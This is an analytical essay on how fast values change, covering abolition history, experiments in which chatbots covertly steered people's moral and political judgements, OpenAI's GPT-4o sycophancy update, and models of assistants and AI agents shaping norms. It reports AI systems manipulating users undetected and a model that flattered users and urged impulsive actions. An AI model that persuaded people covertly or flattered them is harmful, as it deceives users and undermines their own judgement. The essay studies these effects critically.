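Gradualists warned Heyrick that she would lose everything by asking for everything. She answered that gradual plans made the planters just as furious. The record is mixed. In 1792 the House of Commons voted to abolish the slave trade gradually, and the trade remained legal for another fifteen years. Sentience Institute, which studied the British campaign for lessons about animal farming, thinks that partial reforms can help to end an institution in some circumstances. *Movements for social justice*, a 2010 post, starts from a gradualist position but acknowledges that the American civil rights movement and the struggle against apartheid both sought and achieved large, sudden change.

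Apprenticeship may well have helped to get the Emancipation Act through Parliament. If refusing it had carried a 50 per cent chance of ten more years of slavery, that would have meant an expected five more years of slavery, which is worse than four years of apprenticeship. At 30 per cent, the expected figure would have been three years, and the comparison is less clear because a year of slavery was worse than a year of apprenticeship. Campaigners could also accept the bargain and then attack it, as Sturge did. Delay also provokes a backlash. At the end of 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans rebelled, many believing that their owners were withholding a freedom the king had already granted. The authorities executed more than three hundred people.

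Emancipation could also be reversed, which weakens the gradualist reply that small steps are easier to undo. Napoleon restored slavery in Guadeloupe in 1802, eight years after France had abolished it. But apprentices could not recover the years they lost, so it is mainly people not living under the wrong who see delay as a way to keep options open.

The gradualists' best reply is that stopping a known wrong differs from adopting an untried value. Free labour had already been tried by 1834. Heyrick cited the abolitionist Thomas Clarkson's survey of more than 500,000 freed people, most of them in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. She overstated her case when she wrote that he had found no instance of bad behaviour, and she did not mention the 1804 massacre of French colonists there, which followed Napoleon's attempt to retake the colony. Still, Parliament had far more evidence about emancipation than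 the kibbutz founders had about children's houses.

Antigua ended slavery in a day, but it still had to work out what came after, including wages, land, schools and the vote, and people argued about these for generations. It may be possible to split other reforms into quick and slow decisions in the same way. For example, a legislature that does not know whether some AI systems can suffer could quickly require companies to store old systems instead of deleting them, and take much longer to decide whether any of them should own property or vote.

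## AI advisers that shift moral judgement

In several recent experiments, chatbots have changed people's moral judgements within minutes. Campaigners against slavery, by comparison, spent decades on pamphlets, petitions and boycotts to change how people judged it. The speed argument can apply to human values only through some mechanism like these chatbots, because living adults seldom change their minds and younger generations replace older ones slowly. The importance of the experiments depends largely on whether the shifts last and whether people weigh reasons before they change their answers.

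### Five minutes with a chatbot

For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Each participant read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who works poorly or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral the behaviour was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment it deserved. After each description they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then gave both ratings again. In four rounds the chatbot discussed the behaviour and tried to change the immorality rating, and in the other four it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

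If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot was instructed to lower it by bringing up mitigating points, such as the pressure the manager was under. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot was to raise it by emphasising things like foreseeable harm. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. It steered mainly by asking questions and was instructed never to reveal the direction.

Two weeks later, 47 people rated the same behaviour again. The chatbot had tried to raise some ratings for only 26 of them, and these rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 straight after the conversation and 4.7 at the follow-up. It had tried to lower some ratings for all 47, and these fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then 6.8. Ratings of behaviour that nobody had discussed barely moved, from 5.6 to 5.5 and then 5.4. The abstract describes the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the differences between the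 second and third ratings were no larger than chance would explain in either direction.

Punishment ratings changed much less, and the chatbot's overall effect on them had disappeared by the follow-up. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions concerned immorality and that punishment is a separate kind of judgement. Still, if someone's moral outlook had really changed, we might expect them to want a different punishment too.

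Participants also rated the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the influence, but finding no difference in a small sample is weak evidence for that. A person could find a chat about cats and an obvious attempt at persuasion equally convincing, and the ratings don't measure whether anyone suspected that the chatbot was steering them.

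### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

A first rating of 8 partly reflects a person's settled view and partly their mood at the time. The next rating will probably be a little closer to the middle even if nothing happens in between, an effect called regression to the mean. The chatbot always tried to push high ratings down and low ratings up, so this effect would look just like successful persuasion.

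Teng and colleagues test whether regression to the mean explains the shift by sorting ratings of the undiscussed behaviour according to whether the first rating was high or low. Five minutes later, neither group had changed significantly, while ratings of the discussed behaviour had, so regression doesn't explain the immediate shift. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings of the undiscussed behaviour fell, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered did not change. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted.

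The paper doesn't report how far each group moved between the first rating and the last, which would settle the question. Suppose ratings of undiscussed behaviour went from 8 to 8 to 7.4, while ratings of discussed behaviour went from 8 to 7.4 to 7.4. These invented figures fit the reported pattern, but the chatbot would only have brought forward a fall that was coming anyway, leaving no difference between the groups after two weeks.

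Their overall index of persuasion has a similar flaw. For behaviour discussed with the chatbot, it counts any move in the chatbot's direction as a success. For behaviour that wasn't discussed, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so regression to the mean from the two ends of the scale largely cancels out.

Another explanation is that people thought harder. Someone who spends five minutes considering the manager's side and the colleagues' side may drop an extreme view whichever view the chatbot promotes. Since the comparison conversations were about something else, the experiment can't separate the chatbot's steering from people's own reflection. That matters here because reflection would count as deliberation.

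Randomly assigning the direction of the advice avoids both problems. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 124 people to one of two chatbots. One argued from moral rules, and the other argued for whichever choice had the best overall outcome. Participants answered twenty moral dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with their chatbot a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that.

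The harmful act brings a greater benefit in only half the dilemmas, which lets researchers calculate two separate scores. Suppose someone rejects the harm in nine of the ten cases where it achieves little, but in only five of the ten where it achieves a lot. Their outcome-based score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which measures how much the benefit sways them. Their rule-based score is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83, so a person can score fairly high on both.

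The two groups started out alike. Immediately after the discussions, they differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule-based score and 0.98 on the outcome-based score, with each group leaning towards its own chatbot's view. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Regression to the mean would affect both groups equally, so this is better evidence that a chatbot's influence can last for two weeks. But people saw the same twenty dilemmas each time and may have remembered their answers.

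Lyu and colleagues also asked 274 Americans about policies that the chatbots had not discussed, such as compulsory vaccination and legal euthanasia. The shift towards rules was associated with less support for nearly all the policies, while the shift towards outcomes had no consistent effect. This suggests that the influence can spread beyond the original topic, though people answered the policy questions in the same session. Neither research team observed behaviour, so someone who judged the manager more leniently on the nine-point scale might still refuse to hire their own cousin.

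### Following advice without reasons

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested how people respond to a chatbot's advice on everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. The advice came with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. People followed it about as much with no reasons as with good ones, though absurd reasons seemed to put them off. If good reasons had changed their answers, we might call the result very quick deliberation, but people may have checked the advice for nonsense without otherwise relying on the argument.

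In another of their experiments, participants read the same kind of advice attributed either to an AI or to a human philosopher. They trusted the philosopher more but followed both equally. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in twelve countries, likewise found that participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still moved towards the AI's advice.

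### How persuasive AI is, and for how long

Experiments on political persuasion have been much larger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. The leading models moved people's views by roughly nine to twelve points on a hundred-point scale. They were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

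A follow-up project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions, who were offered prizes of up to £1,000. AI was more persuasive than every group. Debaters who had studied transcripts of what the AI would have said in their place still trailed it by about four points.

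The AI's lead seems to have come from its speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. This is asymmetric acceleration within a single conversation, since only one side has sped up. People also had great trouble spotting errors. Their sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

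Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the shift from talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the contests, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Shifts between presidential candidates are smaller to begin with. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a 2024 American experiment in which one chatbot moved Harris voters almost four points towards Trump, and another moved Trump voters 2.3 points towards Harris. These shifts had also weakened after a month.

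But people go back to an adviser, so its influence could build up. Suppose someone discusses the same issue with a chatbot once a month, each conversation moves them ten points, and 40 per cent of any shift survives a month. Their total shift would be 10 points just after the first conversation, 14 just after the second and 15.6 just after the third, and it would level off at about 17. If the chatbot then stopped arguing, only about one point would be left after three months, so most of the shift would depend on the adviser's continued support.

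The longer follow-up suggests this is too simple, because about a seventh of the effect lasted for most of a year. If that remainder is permanent and every conversation adds to it, the total effect could keep growing. No experiment has run long enough to rule this out.

This research measures what individuals say about a few statements and does not show a lasting change in a society's values. Participants' answers mostly moved back over the months, which fits with adult attitudes usually being stable. Their friends and relatives, who had not had the same conversation, may also have influenced them to move back towards their old views. That influence would be weaker if everyone consulted the same adviser.

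### Persuasion in ordinary use

Participants in most of these experiments had agreed to discuss a topic the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to ordinary use. They built their own chatbot service, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

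The slanted version moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point in an imagined yes-or-no vote. Some of the others had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. Four in ten people with the slanted version never came across the argument, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was building up.

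This is reassuring about secret political campaigns, but less so about moral advice. Someone who asks for moral advice has already raised the subject, so an adviser with a moral slant doesn't have to bring it up. The adviser's answer may also be long, whereas the slanted chatbot typically used 54 words on basic income in a conversation about something else.

Suspicion gives people some protection against AI persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less after a warning that it was politically biased. Knowing only that AI wrote a message doesn't seem to help. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved views on policy by nearly ten points on average, and labeling them as AI-written made no significant difference.

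### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that accidentally caused the model to flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, though not all of them would have used it during the few days the update was live.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made one of its models more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, the company scores a model's answers with several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Besides flattering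 users, the updated model encouraged their doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update passed its tests because none of the checks required for launch measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The model did well on standard behaviour tests, and the small share of users who then tried the update liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

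The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted about five days.

Defenders of the speed argument can point to the first two of those days. A company changed an adviser to hundreds of millions of people without announcing it, so nobody outside the company could object beforehand. Nearly everyone got the update at once, so people couldn't see how it affected others before it reached them.

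Someone less worried can point to the correction, which took three days. It is hard to think of a church or school system that could withdraw a bad teaching from so many people so quickly. The missionaries who gave steel axes to the Yir Yoront could not have taken them all back within days, even if they had understood the damage. If a fault is easy to see and one company controls the adviser, the company can correct the fault as quickly as it introduced it.

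But when OpenAI restored the earlier model on Tuesday, that could not undo any decisions users had made over the weekend with ChatGPT's encouragement, such as leaving a job.

### Faults that take longer to show

OpenAI caught the flattery quickly because a person could notice it in a single conversation, but it caught only the severe form. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, notes that people had been reporting for some time that ChatGPT reinforced their delusions, and that the update made an existing problem much worse. Restoring the earlier model therefore returned people to a milder form of the same fault.

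Faults that users enjoy are especially likely to persist. If an AI adviser always takes the user's side in family quarrels, users may be pleased and rate its answers highly, and training on those ratings will reinforce the behaviour. The harm would fall on the relatives, who don't rate the answers.

Small slants are also hard for users to notice. Participants in the basic income experiment did rate the slanted chatbot as more biased, but only by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. No single user could have detected that difference, and Velez and colleagues needed thousands of people and a comparison group to find it. They suggest that outsiders could detect a new slant by asking a chatbot the same questions over time and comparing its answers. This should work well for political topics that an auditor thinks to ask about.

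*Playing with the dials of belief* describes a change that an auditor might not think to question. Suppose a company makes its assistant more soothing and hopeful in conversations about politics. Each reply might seem kind and sensible. But if people gradually became less angry about bad policing, they would also complain less, which could look like a sign that the change was working.

Training a new version of a model can also change how persuasive it is. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues included two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the later stages of training. The newer version moved people's political views 3.5 points further than the older one, which is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A user who talked with only one version could not have noticed the difference.

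The faults that take longest to appear are those that affect how people develop. If an eight-year-old girl starts asking a chatbot to settle every quarrel with her friends, the company will have replaced the model many times before her parents can tell whether she has learned to settle quarrels without a chatbot. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year.

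A company could look for slower effects by keeping some users on an old version. One in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025 would have been half a million people, easily enough to detect a shift as small as the one in the basic income experiment. But if the company waited a year to survey them, everyone else would have received about five updates by then. The company would learn only the combined effect of those updates and would still have to work out which one to undo.

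## A model of values trailing a changing world

The experiments with AI advisers followed people for ten months at most. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), uses a mathematical model to explore what longer use might do. In the model, everyone has a personal assistant that keeps learning its user's values while living conditions keep changing. The researchers' main worry is that such assistants would hold back changes in people's values, which is nearly the opposite of what the speed argument predicts.

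### The two equations

The model has three sets of values: V, the values a user holds now; M, the assistant's picture of them; and E, the values that best fit current conditions. Each is a list of sixty numbers in the simulations, but the argument can be followed with just one, such as how free a worker should feel to leave an employer for a better offer. In a town where the mill hires for life, E is low. As firms begin to hire and fire with every contract, E rises, and a worker who turns down good offers out of loyalty does worse and worse.

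The user learns from experience at a rate *w*, which means that at each step he closes a fraction *w* of the gap between his values and the ones that fit. The assistant updates its picture of him at a rate λ. It also draws him towards that picture at a rate α, for instance by drafting a polite refusal whenever another firm makes an offer, because he has always refused before. As equations:

dV/dt = *w*(E − V) + α(M − V)

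dM/dt = λ(V − M)

The full simulations follow a thousand people, who are also influenced by their friends and change their minds slightly at random. If everyone faces the same conditions, the friends' influence cancels out in the average, so we can leave it out here.

Suppose E rises at a steady speed *v*. The user falls behind at first, but experience pulls him harder as the gap widens, until he moves as fast as conditions do. From then on, V, M and E all move at speed *v*, and the gaps between them stay the same.

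For M to move at speed *v*, λ(V − M) must equal *v*, so the assistant's picture trails the user by *v*/λ. Experience pulls the user forward by *w* times his lag behind E, while the assistant pulls him back by α times *v*/λ. The difference between the two pulls has to be *v*:

*w* × lag − α*v*/λ = *v*

lag = (α + λ)/(λ*w*) × *v*

Tomašev and colleagues use α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, *w* = 0.05 and *v* = 0.002 as defaults, which give a lag of 0.2/0.005 × 0.002 = 0.08. Without an assistant, α is zero and the lag is *v*/*w*, or 0.04. The man with an assistant therefore holds values that fitted conditions 40 steps ago, compared with 20 steps for the man without one.

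### Ten times the speed

The lag depends only on two ratios, *v*/*w* and α/λ. If conditions and human learning both sped up tenfold, the lag would stay the same, which is Hanson's point about clock time. Under asymmetric acceleration, *v* rises and *w* does not, so the lag grows in proportion to *v*.

The harm grows faster than the lag. Tomašev and colleagues measure how well a person's values serve them as exp(−β × lag²). A perfect fit scores 1, and β, which they set at 2, determines how much a poor fit lowers the score.

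| Speed of change | Assistant | Lag | Fit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | no | 0.04 | 0.997 | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | yes | 0.08 | 0.987 | 1.3% |
| 0.02 | no | 0.4 | 0.726 | 27% |
| 0.02 | yes | 0.8 | 0.278 | 72% |

Ten times the speed multiplies the loss by about 86 without an assistant and by about 57 with one. (It would be a hundred in both cases, since the lag is squared, except that nobody can lose more than everything.) In the full model the assistant also acts for the user, on a picture of his values that is older still, and this raises the last loss to 84 per cent.

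Nobody has measured any of these parameters in real people. If β were 0.2 instead of 2, the 72 per cent would fall to 12 per cent. The loss would still grow much faster than the speed, and this pattern seems more trustworthy than any single figure in the table.

A user also trails much less far behind fast change when it often reverses than when it continues in one direction. In the simulations, conditions move 0.002 in a random direction at each step, so after a hundred steps they are typically about 0.02 from where they began. If every step went in the same direction, they would be 0.2 away. With the default *w* and no assistant, a user trails these randomly moving conditions by only about 0.006, ignoring his own random changes of mind.

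Biologists use almost the same mathematics for species in a changing climate. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, describe populations that trail a moving optimum at a constant distance and lose fitness roughly in proportion to the square of its speed. The biological models also include a critical speed, above which the population dies out. A population may recover from one sudden change if it survives the first generations, but it can't catch up with an optimum that never stops moving. The DeepMind equations have no critical speed, since the user eventually keeps pace with any *v*, however badly his values serve him. They therefore can't be used to test whether people break down above some pace of change, as Toffler thought.

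### Recovery from a shock

Some changes are sudden, such as the mill closing. To simulate this, Tomašev and colleagues moved E by 0.8 in a random direction and counted the steps until people were doing 90 per cent as well as before. Recovery took much longer when assistants had more influence, especially if those assistants were slow to update their picture of the user.

If we ignore background drift and random exploration, the differential equations imply that a user without an assistant needs about 25 steps to get back to 90 per cent. The default assistant raises this to about 50, and one with five times the influence (α = 0.5) raises it to about 150. If that assistant also learns five times as fast, the figure falls back to about 50, so an influential assistant does much less harm if it learns quickly that its user has changed.

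In a harsher test, Tomašev and colleagues moved conditions by 1.5 and compared α = 0.1 with α = 0.5. The group with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, but they describe the group with α = 0.5 as trapped. That word is too strong for their equations, because they also prove that the effect of any shock eventually dies away. The run ended 120 steps after the shock, and I calculate from the equations that the α = 0.5 group would have closed almost two-thirds of the gap by then.

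 Full recovery to 90 per cent would have taken about 230 steps, compared with about 80 for the first group.

### The assistant as a brake

The assistant in this model holds its user's values back, whereas people usually imagine AI pushing values somewhere new. It has no goals of its own, but everything it knows about the user comes from his past. The result follows directly from how Tomašev and colleagues define the assistant. M is always an average of earlier values of V, so it can only pull backwards when conditions move in one direction. The model shows how large such a drag could be, but provides little evidence about whether real assistants exert it.

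The drag also has a limited effect on the pace of change. Once the lag has settled, the man with an assistant changes his values as fast as the man without one, only further behind. The pace itself falls only if conditions depend partly on what people value, as they do when voters choose the labour laws. Tomašev and colleagues add this by letting institutions move towards the average person's values at a rate κ. The steady speed then becomes

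*v* / (1 + (κ/*w*)(1 + α/λ))

If κ is 0.05, society moves at half its original speed without assistants and at a third with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation" and treat it as a danger, but it partly eases the concern about speed. In this example, the lag with an assistant falls from 0.08 to about 0.027, because conditions that people help to shape can't get so far ahead of them. This helps less if most of the change comes from technology that few people have any say in.

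*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop that slows change even more. In this model, many people try to estimate a fixed quantity, each using some evidence of their own. An assistant learns from everyone's opinions and reports back, and people treat the report as new evidence even though it already includes their own opinions. With a hundred users, the loop becomes self-reinforcing once people and the assistant each give the other's opinion more than a tenth of its stated weight. Everyone's confidence then grows so fast that new evidence hardly counts, and the group settles on a false answer. In the DeepMind model's terms, *w* falls towards zero.

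Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of this in a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and OpenAI's models. When a new version of a model replaced an old one, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages tended to turn downwards. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. Among the heaviest users, all six measures of variety pointed downwards after updates, but only two did so clearly. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and people's messages to a chatbot could become less varied without their values doing so.

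Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind propose an assistant that reduces its influence when its user's values fall behind. It must also learn faster at that point, or its outdated model of his values will pull them back once its influence returns. The assistant would have to know how far his values are from E, and the researchers accept that it would need indirect signs of this. An assistant that concludes from such signs that a user's loyalty is out of date has taken a position on what he ought to value. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that once we allow for changing preferences, we can't say what a well-aligned AI should do without deciding which changes are improvements.

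Another idea is to predict where the user's values are heading and align the model with that prediction. In an earlier project, *ProgressGym* (2024), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues tested this with language models trained on texts from nine centuries. Projecting past values forward in a straight line worked less well than following values as they changed or using a more elaborate projection, though the results were exploratory. The straight-line projection also failed to predict the recent fall in acceptance of same-sex relationships.

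### Do conditions decide which values are right?

Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims and that their model can't distinguish useful change from harmful change. The word "utility" makes this easy to forget. In a Chinese county in 1850, the values that best fitted local conditions included binding a daughter's feet. Under the model, a mother who refused would count as badly adapted, and an assistant that helped her keep refusing would count as harmful because it slowed her adaptation. If a government starts rewarding people who inform on their neighbours, those who are slow to adapt may stay decent the longest.

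So a large lag shows that people's values serve them badly under current conditions, but not whether the values or the conditions should change. The man who is loyal to his employer could adapt his values, or he could join a union and try to bring back secure jobs.

The claim that values mainly follow conditions is also doubtful. Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2020), in *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development*, compared 109 nations over the twentieth century. Rising secular values predicted later growth in income and schooling, and rising tolerance of outsiders predicted later democracy. Income and democracy did not predict later changes in these values. *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century* reports the same order for secularisation and economic growth. Both findings count against Hanson's view that values follow capacity.

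These findings are not decisive, because one change can precede another without causing it. Ruck and colleagues also had no worldwide surveys from before 1990, so they inferred the values of earlier decades from the later answers of people who had grown up in those decades. Income is also only one of the conditions that E could represent. Still, the version of the model in which people help shape their conditions seems closer to history than the basic one.

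### Assistants with an agenda

The basic model gives the assistant no aim beyond reflecting its user. Developers say they want something like this, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) lists "avoiding steering users with an agenda" as an aim for its models. But an assistant also reflects its maker's choices. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), models should follow a chain of command in which some company rules override any user request, and the company also sets the defaults that apply when nobody has asked for anything else. OpenAI adds that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes. An assistant can also influence users without anyone planning it. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a chatbot with no instruction to persuade still shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns, though the shift soon faded.

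An extension of the DeepMind model covers this case by also pulling the assistant towards a fixed set of developer's values. Suppose this pull is as strong as the pull towards the user's values, and the other rates are at their defaults. If conditions stay the same, the user's values settle halfway between those that fit his life and the developer's. If conditions keep changing and the developer never revises its values, the user's values move at half the speed needed to keep up, and the gap grows indefinitely.

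A developer can also revise an assistant's values overnight. Each revision would then pull every user some way towards the new position, whether or not anything in their lives had changed. The same assistant would now speed up value change, which is the case the speed argument is about. Whether AI slows value change or speeds it up therefore depends heavily on how much of an assistant's outlook comes from its user and how often its developer changes the rest.

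### Learning faster

The remaining assumption is that *w* stays the same for everyone and at every speed. Ruck and colleagues rely on evidence that people form most of their values in their first few decades, which suggests that *w* falls with age. If an older man's learning rate is 0.01 instead of 0.05, his lag without an assistant rises from 0.04 to 0.2. The simulations also keep the same people throughout, so they leave out cohort replacement, which has been one of the main ways societies catch up.

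On the other hand, people might learn faster when the world changes faster. In *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, people who switched between two simulated casinos gave recent results more weight in the one whose odds changed more often. But in the foraging game in *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, both adolescents and adults learned more slowly when conditions were unstable. In both studies the rewards came quickly and people knew what they wanted, so we can't infer much from either result about how people revise a moral view.

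Learning would have to become much faster to offset faster change. To cancel the drag of the default assistant, *w* would have to double, from 0.05 to 0.1. To keep the lag at 0.04 with an assistant and change ten times as fast, *w* would have to reach 1, and people would be closing gaps in their values about as fast as the gaps appeared.

Even that would not be enough for norms whose effects take a long time to appear, such as those about raising children. The model leaves out this delay. If people can see only how well their values fitted conditions 20 steps ago, the lag grows by 20 × *v*, whatever *w* is. That adds 0.04 at the default speed and 0.4 at ten times that speed.

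One way to raise *w* would be to help people see how their values are working out. A city could publish early results from its schools, and an assistant could mention that the last three people who left the mill are glad they did. But assistants could also lower *w* by choosing what their users see. In another extension of the model, a user's lag rises from 0.08 to 0.18 if half of what he learns about the world is filtered through the assistant's picture of him. People who want to keep learning would therefore benefit from getting some of their news from colleagues and neighbours.

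But *w* also measures how readily people adopt whatever conditions reward, and a government can raise that by punishing dissent. A high *w* also makes people follow passing changes. Suppose a crime scare changes which values fit, then ends after five steps. By the time it ends, someone without an assistant and with a *w* of 0.05 will have moved about 22 per cent of the way towards the new values, while someone with a *w* of 0.5 will have moved 92 per cent. To deliberate well, people need to learn a norm's effects quickly but take some time to act on them, and a single number can't represent both. For example, a town council could publish figures on its new policing rules every week and still wait a year before voting on whether to keep them.

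## AI agents that built a culture in a week

The users in the DeepMind model are people, who learn slowly. Culture could change much faster among AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, because they replace one another quickly. Generation time, the time from one carrier of a culture to the next that learns from it, is about 25 years for humans but can be a couple of hours for AI agents.

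In June 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI wrote on a small public wiki, and a complete record of their edits survives. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyses the edits made under 1,201 usernames, treating each as roughly one agent. The median username was active for two hours, and nearly all the activity fell between 16 and 22 June. Agents remembered nothing once their run ended, so new agents could learn from earlier ones only by reading their pages.

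### Copying what was in view

The agents built their wiki usernames from capitalised pieces, as in OpenAIResearchHelperMay08. The names contain 4,128 pieces in total, but only 256 different ones. "Open" appears in 432 names, "Agent" in 295 and "Scout" in 138. Newcomers used a piece about as often as it appeared in the names they could see. If six of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about one newcomer in five used it too. Older names had little influence.

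About two of the five most common pieces changed from one day to the next. "Watcher" was popular on 17 June and "Feb" on 18 June, but by 20 June newcomers preferred "Scout" and "OECD".

A simple model produces much the same pattern. Each simulated newcomer builds a name from three pieces. For each piece, it has a 93 per cent chance of copying from one of the last thirty names, picked at random, and otherwise it makes up a new piece. The 7 per cent rate of innovation is the model's only adjustable parameter, and no piece is better than any other. Researchers had already used models of this kind to explain changing fashions in baby names and pottery.

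The model ends up with 252 different pieces, close to the real 256, but this is weak evidence for the model because De Marzo and colleagues chose the innovation rate partly to fit that number. If 1,201 names have three pieces each and 7 per cent of those pieces are new, the names must contain about 252 different pieces. The model also gets roughly right how many pieces were common and how many were rare, which is more impressive. Some of the apparent copying may also have another cause. Many of the agents worked with public statistics, so an agent using OECD figures might have put "OECD" in its name without looking at any other agent's name.

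The agents chose where to write in a similar way. When a page took up a fifth of the last hundred lines in the wiki's list of recent edits, about a fifth of the agents joining an existing page chose it. A page's visibility in that list mattered much more than how many authors it had had.

Agents also copied wording, mainly from the page they were writing on. De Marzo and colleagues tracked 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" as labels for the same thing. When the page favoured one form and the latest uses across the wiki favoured the other, agents followed the page 72 per cent of the time. Each page therefore became fairly consistent but differed from other pages. The label "#4" is better evidence of copying than "OECD", because agents had coined it on the wiki.

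### Two thousand years in a week?

A week has 168 hours, enough for 84 two-hour lives one after another. Eighty-four human generations of 25 years take 2,100 years, the span from the last decades of the Roman Republic to the present.

The count is rough because many agents were working at the same time, with 505 new names appearing on 16 June alone, and an agent could copy a name that another had chosen minutes earlier. Since newcomers copied mostly from the last thirty names, we could instead count how often thirty new names arrived. That happened about forty times, which would make the week equivalent to 1,000 years.

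Both figures greatly exaggerate how much happened. A child spends some twenty years absorbing a language, skills and a sense of right and wrong, while these agents already had all that from training and picked up only a few labels. Nothing they wrote changed their weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. The wiki therefore gave the last agent to arrive no advantage over the first, except what it could read there.

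The copying also involved no selection. The name model works without assuming that any agent did better because it called itself "Scout". In Hanson's terms, this was drift with nothing to correct it, and 84 rounds of it need not change usernames in any particular direction.

Most of what changed was convention. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), conventions can persist because people need to coordinate, while norms also rely on the threat of sanctions. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) suggests testing for a norm by asking whether a group's behaviour becomes more alike, whether the pattern depends on members rewarding or punishing one another, and whether similar groups can settle on different patterns. The wiki's labels became more alike within pages and differed between pages, but De Marzo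 and colleagues don't report any agent punishing another for writing "R4". An agent that used an unfamiliar label may have risked being misunderstood, which is a mild penalty and doesn't require anyone to think the label wrong.

An experiment on values themselves found much less change. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave about 1,200 simulated characters the values of real people from an international survey. The characters each had about six conversations on subjects such as trade unions and the retirement age, and kept summaries of what had happened. By the stricter of two measures, only 2 to 6 per cent drifted, depending on the model. But more than half had failed to express their assigned values in the first place, probably because the model's leanings from training were too strong. Six conversations are few, another AI did most of the scoring,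 and a character's values are not the model's own. Still, agents can seemingly swap labels in an afternoon without their values changing much.

Agents that can be copied don't need generations to spread a habit. An operator can save what one agent has learned and start a thousand copies from it, without anyone having to teach them. Human parents have to teach a norm again to every child, who may refuse it, so copying removes an opportunity for correction. A human group also usually includes people who remember how things were before. De Marzo and colleagues point out that the wiki had no such members, since every agent was new and knew only what was on the screen.

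### Adding selection

Other experiments have let successful agents pass on their strategies. In an early one, Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had twelve agents play a game in which one agent gives another any share of its resources and the recipient gets twice the amount given. After twelve rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

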